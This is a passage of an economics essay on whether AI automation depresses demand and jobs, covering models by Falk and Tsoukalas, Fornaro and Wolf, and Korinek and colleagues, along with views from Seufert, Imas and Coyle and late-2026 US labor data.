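| | Tasks automated | Change in profit, per $1 of original wages | Workers' income, including replacement |
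|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Firms acting jointly | 35% | +6.1 cents | 75.5 |
| Ten competing firms | 66.5% | +1.2 cents | 53.5 |

Competition uses up about four-fifths of the profit the firms could have made from AI. A firm that understands this still can't avoid the loss by automating less. If it automated only 35 percent of its tasks while the other nine firms stayed at 66.5 percent, it would lose nearly as many sales as before and give up much of its savings. Its profit would be 3.8 cents lower than with no automation at all. An agreement among the firms to automate less wouldn't help much either, because each could gain by breaking it and none could easily check how much the others had automated.

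More competition makes the problem worse. A single firm would automate 35 percent of its tasks, two firms 52.5 percent, and a very large number of firms almost 70 percent.

The owners can even end up worse off than before AI. Suppose converting tasks costs nothing and AI costs 80 cents per task instead of 30. Each of the ten firms would save 20 cents per task and lose only 3.5 cents in its own sales, so it would automate everything. But the industry would lose 35 cents in sales for every 20 cents it saved, so each firm's profit would fall by 15 cents per task. If AI cost only 30 cents and conversion were still free, the firms would automate everything even if they decided jointly, so there would be no excess automation. Their profits would rise despite the lost sales, but their workers would lose 70 percent of their income. The joint outcome is therefore best only for the owners. In the original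 example, if society valued a dollar of workers' income at least half as much as a dollar of profit, it would be better to automate nothing.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The firms in the model never have unsold goods. A task produces the same amount whether a person or an AI system does it, and the price falls until customers have bought everything. Automation therefore reduces the firms' revenue, and customers get the same goods for less money. The table leaves out this gain to customers because it includes only profits and workers' income in dollars.

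When Falk and Tsoukalas drop the assumption of fixed output and let AI produce more per task than a person does, the excess grows. Each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by producing more, but when all of them do so the gains cancel out, much as the gains from cigarette makers' advertising did. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that lower prices let each dollar buy more, and that their measure of welfare understates this benefit.

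They also let wages fall as people lose their jobs. Lower wages give firms less reason to automate. If the wage in the example dropped from $1 to 60 cents, competing firms would automate about 28 percent of tasks, and firms acting jointly would automate 9 percent. The excess would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to 19, but everyone who kept a job would earn 40 percent less.

In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, the excess would shrink only slightly, to 28.6 points. It would disappear only if they spent nearly all their profits this way. The fee for AI also leaves the industry permanently, though in a real economy it would become somebody's income, as Polemic Paine pointed out.

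Falk and Tsoukalas assume a single industry and argue that this makes their estimate too low, because people who lose their jobs in one industry also stop buying from others. This is true of the total damage, but the assumption also makes the example hard to apply, because few people spend half their pay on what their own industry makes. If workers in customer support, an industry Falk and Tsoukalas suggest studying, spent 1 percent of their wages on customer support, the excess would be less than one percentage point. Nearly all the lost spending would have gone to grocers, landlords and carmakers, who have no part in the decision to automate.

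The 50 percent figure makes more sense if the "industry" is a large part of the whole economy. But an analysis at that scale also has to include what owners do with their profits, how much firms invest, what new goods people buy, and how the central bank responds.

If the effect is strong, profits should fall in industries where many firms are replacing workers with AI, even though cheaper technology would normally raise profits. Falk and Tsoukalas say that job losses have not yet been large or fast enough to test this. They describe a possible danger and do not claim that it has arisen.

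### Why Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a tax

A tax on each automated task could make firms take into account the sales their rivals lose. In the example, the right tax is 31.5 cents, which is the 35 cents of lost sales minus the 3.5 cents the firm already bears. The tax would cut a firm's gain from automating a task from 66.5 cents to 35, and the firm would stop after automating 35 percent of its tasks.

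A universal basic income would not change a firm's decision about how much to automate. Everyone gets the same payment, whether employed or not, so it adds the same amount to the firm's sales however much the firm automates. The firm would still save 70 cents per task and lose 3.5 cents. A proportional tax on profits would not change the decision either, because the choice that earns the most before the tax also earns the most after it.

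Falk and Tsoukalas ask how to stop excess automation, but a government might care more about whether people can buy what firms make. A basic income would help with that, because in their model it raises sales and profits as well as workers' living standards. The benefit would be smaller if the government paid for it by taxing people who would have spent the money anyway.

Payments only to people who have lost their jobs reduce the excess more, because they lower *l*. If new jobs and benefits replaced 80 percent of lost income instead of 30, the excess would fall to 9 points. If displaced workers earned 20 percent more than before, layoffs would bring the industry more customers. Firms would then automate 9 points too little, so in that case the government should subsidize automation.

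This last case is close to what optimists expect, based on history. Falk and Tsoukalas think it unlikely because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of pay, as AT&T's operators seem to have done. But an industry's sales depend on everyone's income, not just that of the people it laid off. The young women who came after the operators found other jobs, and their spending added to demand. Total spending can therefore recover even if the displaced workers' pay never does.

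The tax has practical problems. The government would have to measure how much each firm automates, and a country that acted alone might drive work abroad. The government would also need a good estimate of how much lost income new jobs will replace, which optimists and pessimists disagree about.

### What owners, investment and central banks could do

Tax Research UK's *AI automation will not be our salvation* (2026), an early response to the paper, connected it with the cost of investing in AI. MacDonell, an economist quoted by Finviz, objected more directly to a similar scenario from Citrini Research. He used Say's argument that the income from production must go to someone, who will probably spend it. He added that the American economy was short of supply rather than demand, and that the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates if spending weakened.

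Fornaro and Wolf's model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026) includes owners' spending, investment and a central bank. In the model, workers spend everything they earn. Owners like holding wealth as well as consuming, and they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. When AI takes over more tasks, income moves from workers to owners.

Suppose the economy produces 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. Everything sells because workers spend their 60 and owners spend their 40 on consumption and new equipment. AI then raises the owners' share of output from 40 to 43 percent. If the central bank holds the inflation-adjusted interest rate steady, owners in this model still spend 40. Output then falls to 93, the level at which 40 is 43 percent of output. Workers get 53 instead of 60, even though the economy could produce more than before.

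Owners invest in order to sell more. When they can see that workers have less to spend, they may not invest all of their own unspent income, though Say assumed they would. Each firm gains by cutting its costs, but together they lose sales, and even some of the firms that automated may sell less than before.

New goods could help by giving owners something else to spend their money on. Marketing could contribute here, as it could not with the unemployed families of the 1930s, because owners have money. Malthus wanted landlords to consume more for the same reason. But owners would need a lot of persuading. Fornaro and Wolf, following earlier research, assume that owners consume only about one cent more a year for each additional dollar of wealth.

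Spending on AI data centres and equipment raises demand while it lasts. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation of full employment, a burst of investment supports the economy at first, and demand weakens once the burst ends. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, also considers the AI investment boom a fragile basis for growth over the next couple of years. But he sees little evidence, even in bullish forecasts, that AI will displace enough workers to require special government policies.

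If the central bank keeps everyone employed, AI causes a boom instead of a slump. In the simulation, potential output eventually rises by 10 percent. Workers consume less at first, because their share of income falls before the new equipment raises output much, but they end up consuming more than they did before AI.

Fornaro and Wolf see two difficulties for the central bank. Firms that need fewer workers will keep everyone employed only if wages fall relative to prices. Employers rarely cut dollar pay, so prices have to rise, and the central bank may have to choose between higher inflation and higher unemployment. Later, after the investment boom, the bank may need to cut interest rates below zero to keep spending up, which it can't easily do. The economy then stays depressed, and firms invest less because sales are weak.

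They therefore suggest that the government pay part of firms' wage costs, or cut taxes on labor, and get the money from owners. This holds down prices by making workers cheaper to employ and moves income to people who will spend it. Unlike the automation tax, it isn't meant to slow automation. The choice between the two policies depends largely on whether governments and central banks can keep total spending up while firms automate. Falk and Tsoukalas leave monetary policy out of their model, so their results can't show whether this is possible.

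Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, and they describe their view of AI as in some ways pessimistic. They consider only AI that takes over existing tasks. If AI also speeds up scientific discovery, firms and owners may expect to be much richer later and so spend more now.

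## Would new demand created under AI employ people?

Even if governments and central banks keep people spending, that spending creates jobs only when somebody has to make, sell or deliver what people buy. Eric Seufert, a digital advertising analyst, expects AI to make selling a bigger part of the economy. In *The Prosperous Society*, a Mobile Dev Memo podcast series he released on July 4, 2026, he argues that AI moves the limit on growth from production to distribution. He uses "distribution" mostly to mean getting a product in front of likely buyers, which is closer to marketing than to shipping or shopkeeping.

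When AI makes software cheap to write, more firms write it, but their customers have no more time to use it. Hardly anyone will find a new app by chance among the millions already in a store, so its maker has to advertise. If AI cuts the cost of building a product from, say, $2 million to $200,000, Seufert expects firms to spend much of the saving on advertising, because their rivals have saved the same money and want the same customers. Duke did the same with his savings from making cigarettes in the 1880s.

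Seufert imagines every restaurant on a street using AI to build its own perfect delivery app. Each restaurant would then have to get diners to install its app and drivers to work for it, while its neighbors tried to do the same. He thinks many would do better to stay on an existing service such as DoorDash.

Platforms sell much of this advertising by auction. Suppose a woman opens a social network on her phone. A game company will pay $20 for a new player, and the platform estimates a 1 in 500 chance that she becomes one, so showing her the game's ad is worth 4 cents. A sock company will pay $2 for a sale, and the platform estimates a 1 in 100 chance that she buys, so showing her that ad is worth 2 cents. The platform shows her the game. If AI then makes it easy for a local climbing gym to advertise, and showing her the gym's ad is worth 5 cents, the game company has to bid more or lose the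 ad slot.

Seufert's answer to Galbraith is that such auctions mostly find people who already want that kind of product. Nobody without a dog buys organic dog food because of an advertisement. But if advertising mainly finds existing wants, much of it may just shift spending from one seller to another. The woman who joins the gym may spend less on games. Seufert argues that customers still gain, because they get products that suit them better and free services that advertising pays for, but they could gain in both ways without any firm hiring anyone.

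He also has a stake in the conclusion. He works in advertising platforms, which he predicts will become "critical infrastructure of the overall economy".

### More products for the same audience

Recorded music fits the first part of Seufert's argument. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly a third of all new uploads. These tracks made up only about 0.5 percent of listening that year. Deezer judged up to 70 percent of those plays fraudulent, meaning that someone had used software to play the tracks in order to collect royalties.

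Apps show a weaker version of the same pattern. New releases on Apple's App Store rose by about a quarter in 2025. The research firm Appfigures estimated that people downloaded slightly fewer apps from Apple's and Google's stores than in 2024 but spent about a fifth more. More developers were therefore competing for fewer downloads, though for more money in total.

If attention is the scarce resource, its price should rise. Advertising revenue at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, rose 22 percent in 2025, to about $196 billion. Meta's average price per advertisement rose 9 percent, as Seufert would expect. But Meta also showed 12 percent more advertisements, so the supply of attention for sale was not fixed. Prices can also rise because advertisements work better, and we can't tell from one company's results whether that or many new bidders caused the increase.

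Meta ended the year with fewer than 80,000 employees, or about $2.5 million of advertising revenue for each. When a manufacturer spent more on selling in 1900, the money went largely to salesmen, clerks and printers. Money spent on Meta's ad auctions goes to data centers and profits as well as staff, so it probably supports fewer jobs per dollar.

### AI as the salesman

Bonsack's machine could roll cigarettes, but people still had to sell them, so trade needed more workers as factories made more goods.

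AI can write an advertisement, make the picture, choose the audience, bid for ad space and answer customers' questions. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta wanted to let advertisers automate the whole process by the end of 2026. A business would supply a picture of its product and a budget, and Meta's software would do the rest.

Seufert expects this to bring in small local businesses that could never manage a campaign before. A restaurant owner could let software run her first campaign without hiring a marketer, so the number of advertisers could grow quickly while the number of people working in advertising fell.

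AI may already be holding back employment in marketing. Goldman Sachs economists see this effect there and in graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. They also find that payrolls outside manufacturing have grown more slowly where firms use more AI. This correlation doesn't show that AI caused the slower growth, because firms in a weak industry might adopt AI to save money. Goldman's August research described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. Marketing is part of that narrow set, which weakens the case for expecting it to absorb workers from elsewhere.

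Goldman counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out firms that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, and it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway. Using a model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June in the industries that AI affects.

AI has also created work, mostly in construction. Goldman estimates that employment in the kinds of construction involved in data centers has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Lichtenberg warns that this figure isn't a headcount and can't be set against the 208,000 layoffs, and that the work ends when the building is done. The work of Britain's railway navvies in the 1830s was temporary too, but the railways created other jobs after it ended. It is too early to know whether data centers will do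 the same.

### Software that shops

AI might also take over the customer's side of the sale. A shopping agent is a program that looks for products on someone's behalf and, if fully autonomous, buys them without asking. Seufert doubts that independent agents of this kind will succeed.

One of his reasons is that an agent could take a commission on each sale, whereas advertisers bid what a customer is worth to them. Suppose two coffee machines cost $100 each and are equally likely to sell, and the agent earns $5 on either. Both makers earn $10 from the sale, but the first earns nothing afterward, while the second expects another $200 from selling capsules. The second maker would bid far more in an auction, but the agent has no reason to prefer its machine.

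Seufert regards this as a defect, since the agent can't identify which sale creates the most value. But the customer, who pays the $200, might prefer an adviser who doesn't earn more by steering her to the capsules.

Seufert's point about retailers is more convincing. A large retailer uses records of what people buy to set prices, recommend products and sell advertising, and an agent would come between the retailer and those records. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its Comet browser from shopping on Amazon for customers. He adds that many merchants earn too little on each sale to pay another commission, and that an agent relying on past sales would overlook new products.

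He also objects to fully automatic shopping on moral grounds, because people express who they are by choosing clothes, music and furniture. For toothpaste, he thinks scheduled delivery is already enough.

Even if agents spread, Seufert expects sellers to keep paying for prominence, since someone still has to decide which products an agent considers first. That spending might keep advertising platforms in business, but it offers little to people who work in marketing, because one program would write the sales pitch and another would read it.

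### What richer people buy

Demand could instead move toward things buyers want a human to provide. Imas calls this the relational sector and includes in it teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, tailors and live performers. His opening example is Starbucks, which spent years automating coffee-making before deciding this had been a mistake. It began hiring more baristas per store, and its chief executive said handwritten notes on cups and better seats had led more customers to stay.

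Imas bases his argument on how people's spending changes as they get richer. Suppose a family spends $10,000 a year on food and the price of food halves. If it buys the same food, it has $5,000 left over. The family may buy a little more food because food is now cheaper relative to other things, which is a price effect. It is also better off, and may spend the rest on restaurant meals or music lessons, which is an income effect.

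Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated in 2021 that income effects explain over 75 percent of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services. Imas expects AI to have a similar effect by making people richer, since richer people already spend relatively more on things that involve other people. In 2022, American households in the top fifth by income spent about 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

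The 75 percent estimate supports only part of this. Services include banking and streaming as well as haircuts, so a shift toward services doesn't show that customers care whether a person provides them.

Imas relies on experiments for that. In one, he and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some others, chosen at random, could not have it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off.

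In newer work with Graelin Mandel, Imas had people bid for art prints described as made with or without AI. People valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but an AI-made print only 21 percent more. Imas thinks the increase was smaller for AI-made prints because people assume a machine could always make another.

Art is a favorable case for Imas's argument, because its buyers have long cared who made it. The experiment didn't test whether patients would pay more for a human nurse, or parents for a human teacher. Imas points out that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, but customers may value some of those workers only because no machine can do the job yet.

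### How much would workers earn?

Imas claims only that the relational sector will keep the labor share, the part of a country's income that goes to workers, well above zero. The share could still fall sharply. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. AI doubles output to 200. People spend 60 on the relational sector, where workers receive 80 percent of the money, and 140 on automated goods, where they receive 10 percent. Workers then earn 48 plus 14, or 62. The labor share has fallen from 60 percent to 31 percent, although workers as a group earn slightly more than before.

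He also limits the argument to rich countries, and is more worried about poorer ones that have developed by making commodities for export. He acknowledges that land, energy and computing power could absorb a lot of the new income.

The economist Philip Trammell raised a stronger objection in the comments on the essay. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than they were then. Yet almost none of today's spending goes to human performers, presumably because inventors kept coming up with other things to buy. If AI speeds up invention, the share of spending that goes to other relational work could shrink in the same way.

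Imas had argued in the essay that artisans declined because most households were poor and chose the cheaper machine-made version. Once cheap goods are plentiful, he thinks, people will want the human version again. This may be true of shirts, but it doesn't answer Trammell's point about products that didn't exist before. Joachim Hubmer's study of spending, which both men cite, fits either view. Richer households spend a larger share of their money on labor-intensive goods, but technological change has still pushed the labor share down.

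Another reader objected that Imas assumes the gains from AI will reach most people. An accountant who has lost her job to AI can't afford a tailor. If the income from AI goes mainly to owners who save most of it, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model, the relational sector will have far fewer customers.

### Autor and Korinek

The Carnegie Endowment lists the economist David Autor, with a qualification, among the people excited about AI and jobs, and the economist Anton Korinek among those who are alarmed. Both study how technology changes work.

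Autor and Neil Thompson argue, in a paper Imas summarizes, that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. Accounting software took over the simpler tasks of bookkeeping clerks. The remaining work needed more expertise, so wages rose but fewer people qualified for it. Inventory systems took over the harder tasks of warehouse workers, so more people could do the job, and employment rose while wages fell. On this view, AI will make people's skills worth either more or less.

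Korinek thinks artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, would break this pattern. In remarks quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), he says "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution" that eventually rewards workers, and that labor may become "optional for the economy".

Radiology has so far fit Autor's account. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five or perhaps ten years. Ten years later radiologists are in short supply, even though the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that American regulators have cleared. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* explains that radiologists also check patients' histories, judge how urgent a case is, talk to people and sign the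 report. Meanwhile, an aging population has raised demand for scans.

But Korinek is talking about AI that could do all of those tasks, so this example can't show that he is wrong. Autor and Thompson also consider that possibility, and write that if human expertise lost its economic value, societies would need some way other than wages to distribute income. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how capable AI will become, and how soon.

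### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek has also tried to quantify the range of possibilities. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy up to the start of 2030. They present their scenarios as illustrations and assign them no probabilities. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September.

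The model divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent work in cognitive occupations, which include managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff. The rest include builders, drivers, cooks and care assistants. In the model, AI can do only the cognitive work, and people who lose those jobs look for work mostly in the other group.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
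| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Share of all tasks affected by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| *Results in 2030* | | | |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
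| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15.4 percent a year by 2030. Workers as a group still earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income falls by a quarter while output rises by a third. Owners of capital receive almost all of the gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9 percent of output to cognitive workers would make up their losses and still leave everyone else much better off, but they know of no precedent for transfers that large in response to new technology.

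The row for new human tasks, the part of the model closest to the claim that AI will bring new occupations, is an assumption. Korinek and colleagues took it from earlier research, which found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987 and ran at about half that rate over the next thirty years. The modest scenario continues the later pattern, and the extreme scenario has no new tasks. So the model can show how much difference new work makes, but it can't predict how much new work there will be.

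In Barger's tables, trade took a growing share of the labor force. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, people instead leave sales and office jobs for work on building sites and in kitchens and warehouses. Wages for that work rise by a third in the extreme scenario, partly because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. That omission is also the main reason they stop the model at 2030.

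The two groups don't match Imas's relational sector either. Teachers, nurses, therapists and clergy are among his best examples of workers whose presence people value, but the model classifies them all as cognitive workers whose tasks AI can take over. If Imas is right about them, the model overstates how much of their work AI will replace.

The model also leaves out how layoffs can reduce other firms' sales, so a slump in demand would push unemployment above the model's figures. It leaves out differences between workers within each group, so in the model a displaced manager who finds work as a builder earns a builder's full wage from the first day.

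### What the extra output is for

The economist Diane Coyle cites these scenarios as an example of a gap in the research. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), she writes that researchers studying AI nearly always ask how much it will raise productivity, and few ask what the higher productivity will be for. In her view, an economy grows by solving problems that people care about, and a problem stops driving growth once someone has solved it.

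Lighting is one of Coyle's examples. In the mid-nineteenth century, someone had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, it took less than half a second of work. Electric light is now essential, but generating electricity makes up only about 2 percent of Britain's economy. Printing, which once put scribes out of work, makes up 0.5 percent. Coyle expects AI to become essential and cheap in the same way, while a growing share of spending goes to other things.

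She predicts that those other things will depend on human relationships, including trust between companies and customers, and perhaps on handmade goods. This is close to Imas's view, and Trammell's objection also applies to it. The history of lighting shows that a cheap technology can shrink as a share of the economy, but not that people will do the work in the part that grows, since machines could make many of the new things too.

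Part of a marketer's job has always been to find out what people would pay for, as Procter & Gamble did before it launched Crisco. If production becomes very cheap, this could be the most useful thing a marketer does. But AI can also run surveys, read reviews and test products on small groups of customers, so companies could need more research without hiring more researchers.

### American jobs in late 2026

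American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Revisions also lowered the combined totals for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A month earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) had shown a gain of 165,000 for October.

Unemployment nevertheless fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, because about 178,000 people left the labor force. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force has shrunk by a million in a year. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted in the article, thinks this shows an economy at or near full employment, with few people left to hire. But anyone who lost a job to AI and gave up looking would also have left the labor force, and the unemployment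 rate excludes such people just as it excludes retirees.

Among the kinds of work Imas would call relational, health care added 17,000 jobs that month, while leisure and hospitality lost 31,000. One month of data is weak evidence about a shift that could take decades. Pay is a more serious problem for his argument, at least for now. Imas expects people to spend more on human services because AI has made them richer, but average hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than it had a year earlier.

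Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May and only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. But Goldman finds that people who have already lost their jobs still take about five weeks longer to find work, and that workers aged 35 and over have been hit hardest (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

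Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects more layoffs in the next recession. He estimates that if AI eventually raises productivity by 15 percent, it could displace up to 9 percent of workers along the way (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Companies have usually automated in bad times. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady when the economy was growing, but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered.

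Briggs also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. For every percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in those occupations fell by an extra 4 percent over five years. A company that has learned to run its advertising with AI may therefore keep its marketing staff while sales are good and dismiss them when sales fall and other firms are also cutting jobs.
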